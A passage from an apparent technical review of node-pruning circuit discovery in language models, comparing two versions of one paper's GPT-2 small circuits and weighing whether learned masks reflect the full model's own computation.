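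They also warn that a circuit's measured accuracy can depend on how strictly it is tested. A strict test keeps only the selected edges. A looser, more common test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was 12% on the strict test and about 97% on the looser one. In Pythia 70M, the difference was 22 percentage points.

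Node pruning is closer to the looser test, because it keeps all the outgoing connections of each part it retains. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied edges between components, not the neurons inside them, so neuron circuits could vary to a different degree.

### The circuits in the two node-pruning papers

Haider and colleagues published per-layer counts for GPT-2 small in both versions of their paper, so readers can see how much the circuits changed. Both tables number the layers from 0.

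| Task | Version | MLP blocks kept | MLP neurons kept | Heads kept | Layers with heads |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Names | First | All 12 | 24,564 | 21 | 0, 9, 10, 11 |
| | Revised | 0, 1, 5, 6, 8, 11 | 9,735 | 34 | 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 |
| Pronouns | First | 0, 7, 11 | 1,333 | 37 | 0, 4, 9, 10, 11 |
| | Revised | 0, 3, 7 | 3,291 | 32 | 0, 3 to 11 |
| Greater-than | First | 0, 1, 8, 9, 10 | 4,570 | 28 | 0, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
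| | Revised | 0, 1, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 3,366 | 9 | 0, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

The first version's summary table lists 12,300 active MLP neurons for the name task, but that is the number removed, as the per-layer counts and the 33.4% sparsity figure beside it show. The column also gives the number of removed MLP output coordinates as the number active.

The name circuit changed most, losing six blocks that contained 12,050 retained neurons. The first version described all the MLP blocks as essential for this task, but the revised circuit works with half of them. A neuron's survival in one pruning run is therefore weak evidence that the task needs it.

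The second circuit has 13 more attention heads than the first and uses heads in three layers where the first has none, so it is not just a trimmed version of the first. Those heads may compute some of what the missing MLP blocks computed. Neither circuit is clearly the better description of GPT-2 small. The first has almost the same logit difference as the full model (3.20 against 3.18), while the second has a lower KL divergence than the first (0.47 against 0.61).

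The change in training objective may explain part of the difference. In the first version, the sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.1 for MLP blocks and 5.0 for hidden neurons. Haider and colleagues kept the weight on blocks low to avoid removing large parts too aggressively. The low weight probably helps explain why all 12 blocks were kept on the name task, but it cannot be the whole reason, because training with the same weights removed nine blocks on the pronoun task.

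The greater-than circuit was much more stable. The revised circuit keeps all five of the earlier MLP blocks and adds the last one, and its heads are in the same five layers. Since the two circuits were found with different objectives, this agreement suggests that those layers matter for the task. The agreement may not extend to smaller parts, because the number of heads fell from 28 to 9 and the published counts do not identify individual neurons.

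### Whether the masks build a new solution

An optimiser found all these circuits, and it can combine the model's parts in new ways. GPT-2 small has $2^{55{,}464}$ possible combinations of masks, and training needs to find only one that scores well. The resulting circuit may therefore work in a way the full model does not, which is the lottery-ticket risk that Haider and colleagues acknowledge.

The invented block with two cancelling neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose that on the clean prompt neuron 1 adds 1.0 to the logit difference and neuron 2 subtracts 1.0, and that swapping the names reverses both effects. The two cancel in the full model, but if the masks keep neuron 1 and patch neuron 2, neuron 2 also adds 1.0, and the block's contribution rises from 0 to 2.0. Neuron 1's effect is unchanged, but the block now helps to choose the name, which it does not do in the full model.

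Haider and colleagues' first defence is that a circuit has to overcome the corrupted activations. This requirement rules out some false circuits. For example, a circuit that favoured "Mary" regardless of the prompt would fail when the names were swapped.

However, the corrupted activations favour the wrong answer only when added together, and some of them individually favour the right one. Neuron 2's corrupted value does, and so would that of any other counterweight. The optimiser can patch exactly those neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest there may be many of them. Such patching could explain why the revised name circuit's logit difference is 5.0, well above the full model's, although the margin term could have the same effect without it.

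Their second defence is the stability of the name circuit in Llama 3.2 1B, where some attention heads survived in all five training runs. This is very unlikely to be luck. If each run had kept 58 of the model's 512 heads at random, the number in the circuit they describe in detail, the chance that any head would survive all five would be about 1%.

For MLP neurons, the only evidence is that each layer kept a similar number across runs. In layer 9, the published circuit has 1,973 of 8,192 neurons. Two random selections of that size would share only about 475 neurons. If many neurons are interchangeable, as in the "an" group, different runs could easily keep different ones. Haider and colleagues could check this by measuring the overlap between the circuits they already have.

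Even perfect overlap would not fully answer the objection, because all five runs used the same model, task and loss and could therefore all arrive at the same new solution. In the cancelling block, for example, patching neuron 2 would have the same benefit in every run. Stability shows that a result does not depend on the starting point, but a consistent bias in the search would also produce stable results.

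The third defence is that the surviving heads' roles match those in the known GPT-2 small circuit. The clearest cases are head 15 in layer 14 and heads 12 and 20 in layer 15, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit relative to that of the repeated name.

The evidence for heads that suppress the repeated name is less clear. Haider and colleagues score each head by its effect on the right name's logit minus its effect on the repeated name's. A head that lowered the repeated name's logit would have a positive score, but the heads they label as suppressors have negative scores, so by the stated formula these heads raise the repeated name's logit relative to the right name's. They also describe heads 6 and 13 in layer 15 in one passage as attending to the repeated name and in another as attending to the right name.

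Even the clear cases are limited evidence, because a new solution assembled from a trained model's parts would probably also use its name-copying heads, since they are the obvious way to output a name. Comparing each head's behaviour in the circuit with its behaviour in the unpruned Llama model would be more informative.

Haider and colleagues could measure the risk directly with a control experiment, training the same masks on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. If the resulting circuits also produced the right name, high accuracy would be poor evidence that a circuit reflects what the trained model does. If they failed, the objection would be much weaker, although the masks could still be recombining trained neurons in ways the full model does not.
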